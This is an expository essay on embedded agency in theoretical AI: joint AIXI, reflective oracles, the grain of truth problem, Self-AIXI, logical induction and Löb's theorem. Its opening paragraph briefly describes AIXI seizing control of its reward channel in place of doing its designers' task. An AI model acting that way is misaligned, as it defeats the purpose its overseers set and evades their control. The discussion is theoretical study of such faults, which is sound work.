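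Some of AIXI's faults as a target don't come from its missing self-model. AIXI is designed to maximise the number on its reward channel, so it may take control of the channel instead of doing the task its designers wanted. The anonymous specialist agreed that this might happen, and compared it to a person taking drugs. A complete self-model would probably make AIXI better at taking control of the channel.

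On the whole, the critics have shown that a closer approximation to AIXI is not necessarily a better physical agent, but not that approximations are bound to fail. Several of the repairs discussed so far are small.

### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

Most of this debate relied on examples. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to replace them with theorems in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In a note of the same title, Wyeth (2025) explains that he had looked for a solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent but found none.

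They study a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own acts as well as its percepts. Ordinary AIXI takes the acts as given. Joint AIXI treats the whole history of alternating acts and percepts as one long sequence and applies Solomonoff's mixture M to it. If h is the history so far, the probability of percept e after act a is

M(h, a, e) / M(h, a).

It then plans with these probabilities in the usual way.

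Joint AIXI therefore treats its own acts as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In the first, the prize is on the left and the agent goes left 90 per cent of the time. In the second, the prize is on the right and the agent goes right 90 per cent of the time. Going left raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90 per cent, and going right does the same for the second. Whichever way the agent goes, it expects a 90 per cent chance of the prize. Ordinary AIXI would put the chance at 50 per cent, because its choice is not evidence of where the prize is. Decision theorists call joint AIXI's reasoning evidential.

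Joint AIXI's actions still come from a rule that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual convergence guarantee doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and adapt earlier results about sequences in which only some digits follow a rule.

Their main negative result uses a very simple world, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. Joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match its action. If it gave the right reward a probability of 0.9 on a hundred occasions, those occasions alone would reduce the probability of the whole sequence to about 0.00003.

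Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because, if the copying world starts with a weight of 1/1000, the probability that AIXI gives to the correct rewards never falls below 1/1000. So joint AIXI's predictions are not always within a fixed factor of ordinary AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the reverse also holds, so that joint AIXI sometimes predicts far better, but they don't prove it.

Their positive result depends on a small change, rescaling M's probabilities for the next digit so that they add up to 1. With this change, joint AIXI eventually predicts every percept correctly in any deterministic world in its class that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses all the acts.

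Together, the two results explain what goes wrong in the copying world. Suppose the unadjusted predictor gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0.0001, and the possibility that no reward will ever come the remaining 0.3999. After the adjustment, the correct reward has a probability of about 0.9998. So joint AIXI learns that the wrong reward won't come, but without the adjustment it can keep giving substantial probability to its percepts ending. This is almost the opposite of the fault Bensinger found in AIXI.

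The theorems leave most of the alleged failures unproved. They concern predicting percepts rather than choosing good acts, and none of them covers anvils, exposed code or Christiano's models. The positive result applies only to deterministic worlds, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random ones. The negative result requires an adversary, but a real joint AIXI would choose its own acts and might never produce the harmful series. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable worlds.

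Wyeth is nonetheless optimistic. In his online series *AIXI Agent foundations*, he proposes to state AIXI's supposed limits rigorously, and predicts that many can be repaired or won't arise in practice.

Joint AIXI also helps show when the omission itself does harm. Ordinary AIXI never predicts its own acts, so its predictions don't suffer from the lack of a hypothesis that generates them. Once an agent does predict its acts, diagonalisation becomes a direct obstacle, because the rule that produces those acts differs from each of the agent's hypotheses in at least one situation. Wyeth and Hutter therefore favour the reflective version of AIXI, which uses a special oracle so that the agent's hypotheses can include one that generates its own acts.

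## Can randomised oracles put the agent back among its own hypotheses?

CONTRARY, the agent that does the opposite of its forecast, makes every forecast that names a definite act false, but a forecast that gives a probability can be correct. Suppose the agent reads a forecast that it will go left with probability p, and then goes left with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 0.8 makes the true probability 0.2, and a forecast of 0.3 makes it 0.7, so both are false. But a forecast of 0.5 makes the true probability 0.5, so it is correct even though the agent reacts against it.

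A stricter contrarian can still make every forecast wrong if it can read p exactly. It always goes right when p is 0.5 or more, and always goes left when p is less. A forecast of 0.5, for example, makes the true probability of going left zero.

The milder agent's reaction changes gradually with the forecast, and a gradual reaction always has a fixed point, where the true probability equals the forecast. The true probability can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. The determined contrarian's reaction jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals the forecast. A predictor that works for both agents must therefore give them information about p without letting them read it exactly.

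### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe a predictor of this kind. It answers only yes-or-no questions about probabilities, and it answers some of them at random. A question to the oracle O consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. The program may toss coins, and it may consult O. The question is whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. In the form given in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, O is reflective if it obeys two rules for every such question:

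- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers no.

When neither rule applies, O may answer yes, answer no, or choose between them at random with any odds. Its answers are independent of each other, even when a program repeats a question.

O has this freedom when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, and may also have it when T sometimes runs forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never stops with probability 0.2.

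| Value of p | O's answer |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Yes |
| From 0.3 to 0.5 | Free |
| Above 0.5 | No |

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a slightly stricter version, in which O must use a single number q in the free range. It answers yes for every p below q and no for every p above q, and may randomise only when p equals q. If q is 0.4, O treats T as a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, so the 0.2 probability that T runs forever is divided between the two outputs.

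The contrarian agent can now only ask O whether its own probability of going left is greater than 1/2, then go right on a yes and left on a no. Let r be the probability that O answers yes, so the agent goes left with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, the agent would go left with probability above 1/2, so O would always have to answer yes, making r equal to 1. If r were above 1/2, O would always have to answer no, making r equal to 0. The only consistent value is 1/2.

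Other contrarians also fail to contradict the oracle. One that asks about a probability of 0.3 instead of 1/2 gets a yes 70 per cent of the time and so goes left 30 per cent of the time. One that asks its question 1,001 times and reverses the majority answer still goes left half the time, because the majority of 1,001 fair coin flips is equally likely to fall either way.

The proof about CONTRARY remains valid, because it concerns forecasts that name one act. For a contrarian, a probability of 1/2 is little more useful than the answer "unknown". The oracle is more useful to agents that don't defy their forecasts. For example, if an agent's code always sends it left, O answers yes for every p below 1.

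### Why a consistent oracle exists

O has to be right about infinitely many programs at once, and many of them depend on O's answers about one another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that this is possible using two infinite tables. One lists the probability that O answers yes to each question, and the other lists the probability that each program outputs 1.

A pair of tables may be inconsistent, so they define what counts as an acceptable correction:

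1. The entry for a question becomes 1 if the program's listed probability is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any entry from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
2. The entry for a program becomes whatever its next step of computation implies. If the program is about to toss a fair coin, for example, the new entry is the average of the entries for the two states that could follow. If it is about to consult O, the average depends on the chance of a yes in the other table.

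A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if it is an acceptable correction of itself. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for infinitely many entries guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem allows a table entry to have a range of acceptable corrections, but it doesn't allow gaps. As a program's probability rises past p, the entry for the question goes from 0 to 1, and this would be a gap if O had to give a definite answer at p. The proof works because O can randomise at p, which makes every value from 0 to 1 acceptable there and fills the gap.

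The fixed-point theorem does not show how to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* adds a search that approaches one. At stage k, the search assigns each of the first k questions a probability of yes, chosen from the multiples of 1/2^k. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the results already break a rule. If they don't, it refines the probabilities and adds another question. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries different probabilities. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the search revises any given answer only finitely many times. At least one reflective oracle is therefore limit computable.

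No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, because a contrarian could run that program instead of consulting O, calculate the probability of a yes, and act against the result with certainty.

Reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem either. Suppose someone asks O about a program that runs a second program and outputs 1 if the second one stops. O must answer yes if the second program stops, but it may also answer yes if that program runs forever, because neither rule applies in that case.

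### Matching pennies

Two players, Ann and Bob, each show one side of a penny. Ann wins a dollar if the sides match, and Bob wins one if they differ. If both players are ordinary programs that know each other's code, each may try to simulate the other before choosing, and then neither finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to find the poisoned cup by working out what his opponent expects him to think. Giving both players a halting oracle would not solve this problem.

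With a reflective oracle, each player needs only one question. The player writes a small program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(heads) − u(tails) + 1) / 2,

where u(heads) and u(tails) are the player's expected winnings from each choice. This probability is above 1/2 when heads is better and below 1/2 when tails is better. The player asks O whether E outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then shows heads on a yes and tails on a no.

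Let a be the probability that Ann shows heads and b the probability that Bob does. Ann wins with heads if Bob shows heads, so u(heads) is b and u(tails) is 1 − b, and her E outputs 1 with probability b. Bob's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were above 1/2, Bob would show tails for certain, and then so would Ann, making a 0. If a were below 1/2, Bob would show heads for certain, and then so would Ann, making a 1. So a must be 1/2. This means Ann randomises, which she does only if she gets a borderline answer, so b must also be 1/2.

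This is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. The randomness comes entirely from the oracle's answers, and neither player tosses a coin or tries to be unpredictable.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the same holds for every game of this kind with two choices per player. Players who choose by such questions are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle obeys its rules for those questions. They add that the method extends to more choices. Classical game theory starts with a list of players and treats them as a special kind of object. In Fallenstein and colleagues' version, Bob is an ordinary part of the world that Ann asks about, like a rock.

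### The grain of truth problem

In that version of matching pennies, Ann and Bob know each other's code. More often, an agent has to learn from experience how others behave. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game, each with a prior over the other's possible strategies. They proved that the players will eventually predict each other well and come close to a Nash equilibrium if each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some weight to the strategy the other player actually uses.

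It is hard to satisfy because the set of strategies a player considers must also contain the best responses to beliefs about that set. Some small sets do. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such set contains the strategies "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect for ever", where t can be any round or never. A player who expects one of these from the opponent does best with another of them. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it.

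*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. If Bob adds Ann's best response to his hypotheses, his beliefs change, and his own best response may change too. Ann's hypotheses may not contain this new response, and if she adds it, her beliefs change too. A programmer who patches PREDICT has the same problem.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem for a very large class of hypotheses in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The class contains every world that can be generated by a program with coin tosses and access to one fixed reflective oracle. An agent like AIXI that uses this class also belongs to it.

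The agent's predictions belong to its class of hypotheses because the oracle supplies the probabilities that programs lose by running forever. Rescaling the probabilities of Solomonoff's predictor to add up to 1 takes it outside Levin's class, but a program with access to the oracle can produce probabilities that add up to 1 without rescaling.

The agent's choices belong to the class because it only has to compare the expected rewards of two acts, which it can do with one question to the oracle, as Ann and Bob do. Exact ties make AIXI's best act harder to compute, but here the oracle can give either answer to a tie, because both acts are best.

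Each agent therefore considers the hypothesis that its world contains several of these agents. If the agents use the limit computable oracle, they are limit computable too.

### Does a grain of truth make agents play well?

An agent may have the right hypothesis and still behave badly. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* illustrates this with a version of matching pennies in which Ann and Bob don't know what game they are in, or even that there is another player. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and Bob always shows heads, so Ann wins two rounds in three. Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of Ann's pattern. But both players began with a strong belief that departing from their routine would end all reward for ever. Their routines keep earning something, so neither player takes the risk. AIXI can get stuck in the same way if its programming language is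 an unlucky choice, and the oracle does not prevent this.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoid this outcome with Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. It sometimes picks a hypothesis in which leaving the routine is safe, and so gathers the evidence it was missing. In any computable game, with any number of players, the probability that each agent's policy is within a chosen margin of the best response approaches 1 over time. This result covers only situations that arise in play, because the agents learn nothing about those they never reach.

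Kalai and Lehrer's problem concerned players who simply maximise expected reward, without Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to that problem, and they supply one. They construct a strategy ζ that belongs to the class and gives some weight to every strategy in it. To compute its next probability, the program for ζ has to divide by the probability it gave to the actions so far. It uses Kleene's theorem to obtain its own text and queries the oracle about that text, so it never has to run itself.

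Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the players know the game and each expects the others to follow ζ, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of a near-equilibrium, without deliberate exploration. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round will each end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player who maximises expected reward never has a reason to prefer a random choice to the best definite one.

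Earlier theorems seemed to rule out any such result. John Nachbar listed several reasonable conditions and proved that no set of strategies could meet them all. One of them, purity, requires that for every random strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that only chooses acts the random strategy was reasonably likely to choose. The oracle's class doesn't meet this condition, so his theorem doesn't rule the result out. The proof uses diagonalisation, which also kept AIXI out of its own hypotheses. If all the programs are numbered, the class contains a strategy that, at step t, asks the oracle what program t would do and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is program t for some t, so at step t it chooses an act that the diagonal strategy would never choose, and it can't be the counterpart that purity requires.

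Another objection, from Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that players randomise only when two acts are exactly equal in value. Tiny random changes to the payoffs would make exact ties practically impossible, and the players would stop randomising. Wyeth and colleagues reply that such changes require arbitrary real numbers, which their class excludes. The oracle also determines how to share out the probability lost by programs that run forever, so it can make the values exactly equal. This answers the objection, but it means that the players' randomness depends on an oracle that adjusts their beliefs until they are indifferent.

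### Self-AIXI and its model of its own habits

The agents in the 2016 paper still plan as AIXI does, on the assumption that they will choose the best act at every future step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, published in 2023, replaced this assumption with a forecast. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two separate mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture of worlds, ξ. The other is a mixture of policies, also written ζ, which learns from the agent's past acts and predicts its future ones. After a history h, the agent chooses

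argmax(a) Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the reward it expects in ξ if it does a now and then behaves as ζ predicts.

This is much like Dewey's remedy for the button-pressing agent. Self-AIXI looks for an improvement only at the current step. But its improved act becomes part of its history, ζ comes to predict similar improvements later, and those predictions affect the next choice. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's. They also tested rough approximations of both agents, simple enough to run on a computer, in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two. This is some evidence that self-prediction can replace part of planning, but it doesn't show that the proof's conditions hold.

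One of those conditions is that the agent's own policy is among the policies in ζ. Catt and colleagues assumed this and left the search for a suitable class to later work. Adding the policy to ζ does not reliably solve the problem, because changing ζ may change the policy. Wyeth and colleagues proved that reflective oracles provide a class that contains the agent's policy. They also corrected a formula in the original definition, which did not update the agent's beliefs on its latest action.

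The remaining condition, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns acts the agent doesn't take. Roughly, if the agent took another act, its shortfall from the best possible reward must not be much greater than after the act it chooses. If the agent values each step's reward at 90 per cent of the previous step's, the average shortfall can be at most about 11 per cent greater.

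An example shows why some condition of this kind is needed. Suppose the agent is in a hall where it earns 0.1 per step. A door leads to a corridor, and at the far end the agent could earn 1 per step for ever. If ζ predicts that the agent would turn back in the corridor, opening the door looks worthless, so the agent stays in the hall. It never enters the corridor, so ζ never gets the evidence that would correct the prediction. An ordinary AIXI with the same knowledge would open the door, because it assumes it will walk to the end.

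Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it holds for any combination of worlds and policies. So with reflective oracles, Self-AIXI is among its own hypotheses, but its convergence to AIXI still depends on this condition.

### Modelling the agent and its world together

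Self-AIXI learns about its own policy and its environment separately. If the environment contains an exact copy of the agent, nothing the agent learns about its own policy helps it predict the copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Google and several universities, November 2025) removes this separation. Each hypothesis is a universe λ, which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent mixes these universes into one predictor, ρ. Its self-model is ρ's probability for the next action given the history, and its environment model is ρ's probability for the next percept given the history and that action.

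The agent updates its beliefs after each of its own acts as well as after each percept. To choose, it works out for each possible act what to expect given that it performs that act. Joint AIXI chooses in the same evidential way. As in the choice between the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, every act must have a probability above zero, a requirement the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

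The effects are clearest when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program like itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that thinks the other will make the same choice with probability 0.9 expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. A causal reasoner would hold the other player's choice fixed and defect, because defecting then always yields 1 more.

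An agent's prior can lead it to expect that other agents are similar to it. Suppose a universe contains two robots, and each robot's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. If the programs are identical, one description serves for both, so this universe has a much shorter description than any single universe with two unrelated robots. There are also far more ways for the robots to differ, so the agent is not certain from the start that the other robot is a copy of it. But it gives that possibility a much higher probability than it would if its prior treated the two programs as independent. The paper proves that, under a prior of Solomonoff's kind, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

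It also proves that such an agent's predictions become accurate if its mixture contains a grain of truth. These agents then approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' actions correlate with its own. This guarantee is limited because an agent that never defects gets no evidence about what would happen if it did, so it could be wrong about that indefinitely. Further conditions are needed for the agents to approach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are.

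To secure the grain of truth, the paper extends reflective oracles to whole universes. It also offers an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, and proves that one exists. This universal predictor can be queried by the programs in its own hypotheses, so it can predict worlds whose inhabitants use that same predictor. Wyeth's 2025 proposal for unbounded embedded agency also uses a reflective oracle, which the programs behind joint AIXI's hypotheses can query.

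This seems to be the most complete answer so far to the complaint that AIXI leaves itself out of its own hypotheses, but it keeps part of AIXI's old assumption. When the agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* plans in full, it replaces its self-model with whichever policy would earn the most reward. Even if it has good evidence that it tends to stop halfway through long tasks, its plans assume that it will finish them. The paper also describes agents that look only a few steps ahead and then rely on a learned policy, as Self-AIXI does.

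The choice of evidential reasoning is also open to dispute. The paper's two main reasons for it are that it makes cooperation between similar agents possible and that it suits current AI models, which estimate what is likely to follow a given text or act but can't easily work out the effect of an intervention. A causal decision theorist can accept both reasons and still say that the cooperating agent gave up a dollar for nothing, since its choice did not cause the other agent's.

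### What the oracles cost

All of these designs assume that the agent has an oracle, or unlimited time to approximate one. The limit computable oracle is better than one that no program could approximate, but nobody can know when its answers have settled. Approximating it also takes an enormous amount of computation. By stage ten, the search has to give each of ten questions one of 1,025 possible numbers, which allows about 10^30 combinations. A bounded agent without the computing power to simulate itself couldn't run this search either.

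Small cases are easier. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn a finite list of questions about programs into an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria supply the oracle's answers, provided the programs consult the oracle a limited number of times and only about questions on the list. For example, ten questions about programs that each make at most three calls become a game with 70 players. This method may be useful for studying a few interacting programs, but a universal agent's hypotheses involve infinitely many programs.

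The answers can also depend on which reflective oracle the agents have. When two cars meet on a narrow road, they pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right. Each arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Whether "the other driver will keep left" is a correct forecast therefore depends on the oracle. If the drivers had different oracles, they could crash even if both reasoned perfectly.

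Wyeth and colleagues consider the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for people. They think it is more reasonable for one agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Reflective oracles also vary far more than the driving example suggests. For any assignment of probabilities to sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle lets a program compute it. The two rules for the oracle's answers therefore leave much undecided, so a theory that uses reflective oracles has to specify the oracle as well as the agent.

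Finally, the agents in these theorems are equals. They can all consult the same oracle about one another, so none is too complicated for another to predict. A bounded agent has no such oracle and might have to predict a faster or more capable agent. The delivery planner, for example, might have to decide whether to hand tomorrow's routes to an upgraded version of itself whose calculations it can't carry out. Reflective oracles give it no method for deciding how far to trust that version.

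## What can a computable agent reliably believe about itself?

An ordinary program can't consult a reflective oracle, but it can assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't finished. The delivery planner might give a 90 per cent probability to its search ending by ten, and revise that figure as the search goes on. The standard laws of probability don't allow beliefs like this, because they require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so a reasoner that obeys these laws must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating any digits.

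Their alternative, logical induction, is a program that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day. The sentences can be about other programs or about the program's own probabilities.

### Probabilities as market prices

In an imaginary market, every sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 per cent. A slow process publishes theorems. On day n, it might publish everything that has a proof of at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the day's prices.

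Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked only ten dollars. Every share is then worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents on each new share it buys, for ever. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not, counting only the outcomes that the published theorems leave open. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

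This condition forces the prices to reflect any pattern that an efficient program can profit from. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves any single case, though the run may take years. A logical inductor eventually gives the nth case a probability close to 1 by day n, long before the run would finish. If the digits of π follow no pattern that an efficient program can find, the inductor gives a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

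The inductor can also learn to predict halting. If an efficient method generates a sequence of programs that all stop, the inductor comes to expect the nth program to stop, without running it. If the programs run forever but can't be proved to do so, it never becomes certain that they will. But for any computable function f, it learns to give almost no probability to the nth program stopping within f(n) steps. Turing's theorem still holds, because these beliefs become accurate only later in the sequence and may be badly wrong about the early programs.

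### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

The construction combines the traders into one trading firm, which takes on more of them each day and keeps each to a budget. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. The program therefore only has to find prices the firm cannot exploit.

Suppose a rule raises the price of any sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of any sentence it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, where the rule leaves every price unchanged, the firm buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it can't make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the firm's orders vary continuously with prices.

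A program can't always find these prices exactly, but it can search for prices that limit the firm's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars. The firm's total gain is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar. The prices are computable because each day's search covers only finitely many sentences and allows a small error, whereas a reflective oracle must answer infinitely many questions without error.

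### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, let S(n) be the sentence "On day n, the price of S(n) is below 80 cents." Logicians can construct such sentences by much the same method a program can use to obtain its own text. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is true and a share pays a dollar, but if the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and a share pays nothing.

A trader that bought whenever the price was below 80 cents and sold otherwise would trade at every price. The requirement that orders change gradually with price rules this trader out. A permitted trader might buy ten shares at 79 cents or less, sell ten at 81 cents or more, and shift smoothly from buying to selling in between, making no trade at exactly 80 cents.

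The price settles near 80 cents because other prices would give traders an easy profit:

- Suppose the price of S(n) on day n is below 79 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can buy a share on one of those days and wait for the proof that the sentence is true. It then collects a dollar, gains at least 21 cents, and waits for the next such day.
- Suppose the price is above 81 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can sell a share on one of those days and keep at least 81 cents when the sentence turns out to be false.

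Either trader would exploit the market, so neither case can occur in a logical inductor. The argument works for any margin, however small, so the price approaches 80 cents as n grows.

On day n, the price of S(n) is either below 80 cents or not, so S(n) is either true or false; a price of 79.9999 cents, for example, makes it true. But the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80 per cent, and that no efficient method finds a lasting bias in the prices. After day n, anyone who calculates that day's price precisely enough can tell whether S(n) is true, and its later prices move towards 0 or 1 dollar.

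CONTRARY, the agent that reverses its forecast, can use this market instead of PREDICT. Each day it looks up the price of "CONTRARY goes left today" and goes left if the price is below 50 cents and right otherwise. The price approaches 50 cents, which corresponds to a probability of one half, a sensible belief about a long series of such days. Unlike an agent that consults a reflective oracle, CONTRARY can read the exact probability. Only the traders have to react gradually to the price.

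Most of a logical inductor's beliefs about itself are less awkward. Suppose each sentence in a series states that the day's price for some claim is between 60 and 80 cents. The inductor learns to be nearly certain that the sentence is true when the price is 70 cents and false when it is 90. It remains unsure only when the price is close to 60 or 80, and this range of doubt shrinks with time.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

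A sensible reasoner expects its opinion to improve with more thought. If the planner knew that by tomorrow it would be 90 per cent sure of finishing on time, it would have little reason to be only 50 per cent sure today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for a sentence today approaches the probability that it expects, on average, to give the sentence at a chosen later date. They also prove a stronger result, which says roughly that

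P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) is at least about p.

For example, the inductor may currently think A is unlikely, but conditional on its later being more than 95 per cent sure of A, it assigns A a probability of at least about 95 per cent.

Self-referring sentences need an exception. Let A be the sentence "My later probability for A will be below one half." If the inductor supposes that this later probability will be one half or more, it can work out that A is false, so it should not trust that later probability. The exact theorem allows for this by blurring the threshold. If the inductor supposes only that its later probability will be extremely close to one half, it now gives A a probability of about one half.

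In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe logical inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". The theorem concerns a program's trust in the same program after it has run for longer, so it doesn't cover the delivery planner's decision whether to hand its routes to an upgraded version that runs different code.

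The method is also extremely slow. To find each day's prices, the program tries combinations until one works. With 20 sentences and 1,000 possible prices for each, there are 10^60 combinations. The theorems describe what happens eventually but set no useful limit on how long it takes, so we can't tell from them whether the planner's beliefs about itself would be good by the tenth morning or the billionth. The program also doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about, which a planner with a ten o'clock deadline would need to do. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

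### Löb's theorem and trust in proofs

An agent might prefer to rely on proofs instead of probabilities, and act only when it can prove that an act is safe. Such an agent meets a limit that has nothing to do with predicting its own acts. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following about Peano arithmetic, and it also holds for stronger systems of axioms. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable",

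□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence L that states "If L is provable, then P is true." Suppose the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system proves what L states, namely that if L is provable, P is true.
2. The system can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P.
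3. So if L is provable, P is provable, and by the starting assumption P is then true.
4. Step 3 shows that if L is provable, P is true. This is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. The system can check this proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. By step 3, P is true.

The system can therefore prove that its proofs of P are reliable only when it can already prove P. A consistent system can't prove "0 = 1", so it can't prove that a proof of "0 = 1" would be reliable. This means that it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

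Suppose the delivery planner accepts a plan only if it can prove that the plan stays within budget, and it is considering an upgrade that uses the same axioms but searches faster. It tries to prove that any plan the upgrade proves to be within budget really is. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular plan only if it can already prove that the plan is within budget. It therefore can't approve the upgrade's future proofs in general. It could approve an upgrade with weaker axioms, since strong systems can prove that some weaker ones are reliable, but then each version would have to use weaker axioms than the last. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle.

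An agent limited by Löb's theorem may still predict its own acts perfectly. If its program halts, the complete record of the run is a proof of what it does. The limit applies even if the agent never defies a forecast, and more time doesn't remove it. The agent can't prove that its proofs are reliable, but this statement may well be true, unlike a definite forecast that CONTRARY reads before acting, which is always false. Adding the statement as an axiom produces a stronger system with the same limit, much as patching PREDICT produces a new contrarian.

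A logical inductor partly avoids the obstacle by relying on high probability instead of proof. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor learns to be nearly certain that no proof of up to a million characters, or any other computable length, produces a contradiction. The probability it assigns to the axioms being consistent never reaches 1, but it can trust them for practical purposes.

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to a bad choice. Suppose the agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example, which must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, searches for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars." If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

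Let P be "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." If P is provable and the agent searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the five. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the agent takes the five. The agent has proved nothing false, and may even have predicted its own action correctly. Searching for longer only makes it more likely to find the proof.

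### Is the self just one more thing to approximate?

*Strange Loops: Self-Reference from Number Theory to AI* is a LessWrong post that introduces beginners to Löb's theorem and the two bills. One commenter didn't see why self-modelling should be a core difficulty for building AI. The commenter argued that real agents can't model anything perfectly, so they rely on simplifications that work well enough, including simplifications about themselves. People, for example, stop reflecting on their own thinking after a few rounds. If they notice that the process would never end and that they would starve, that observation is itself a useful simple model.

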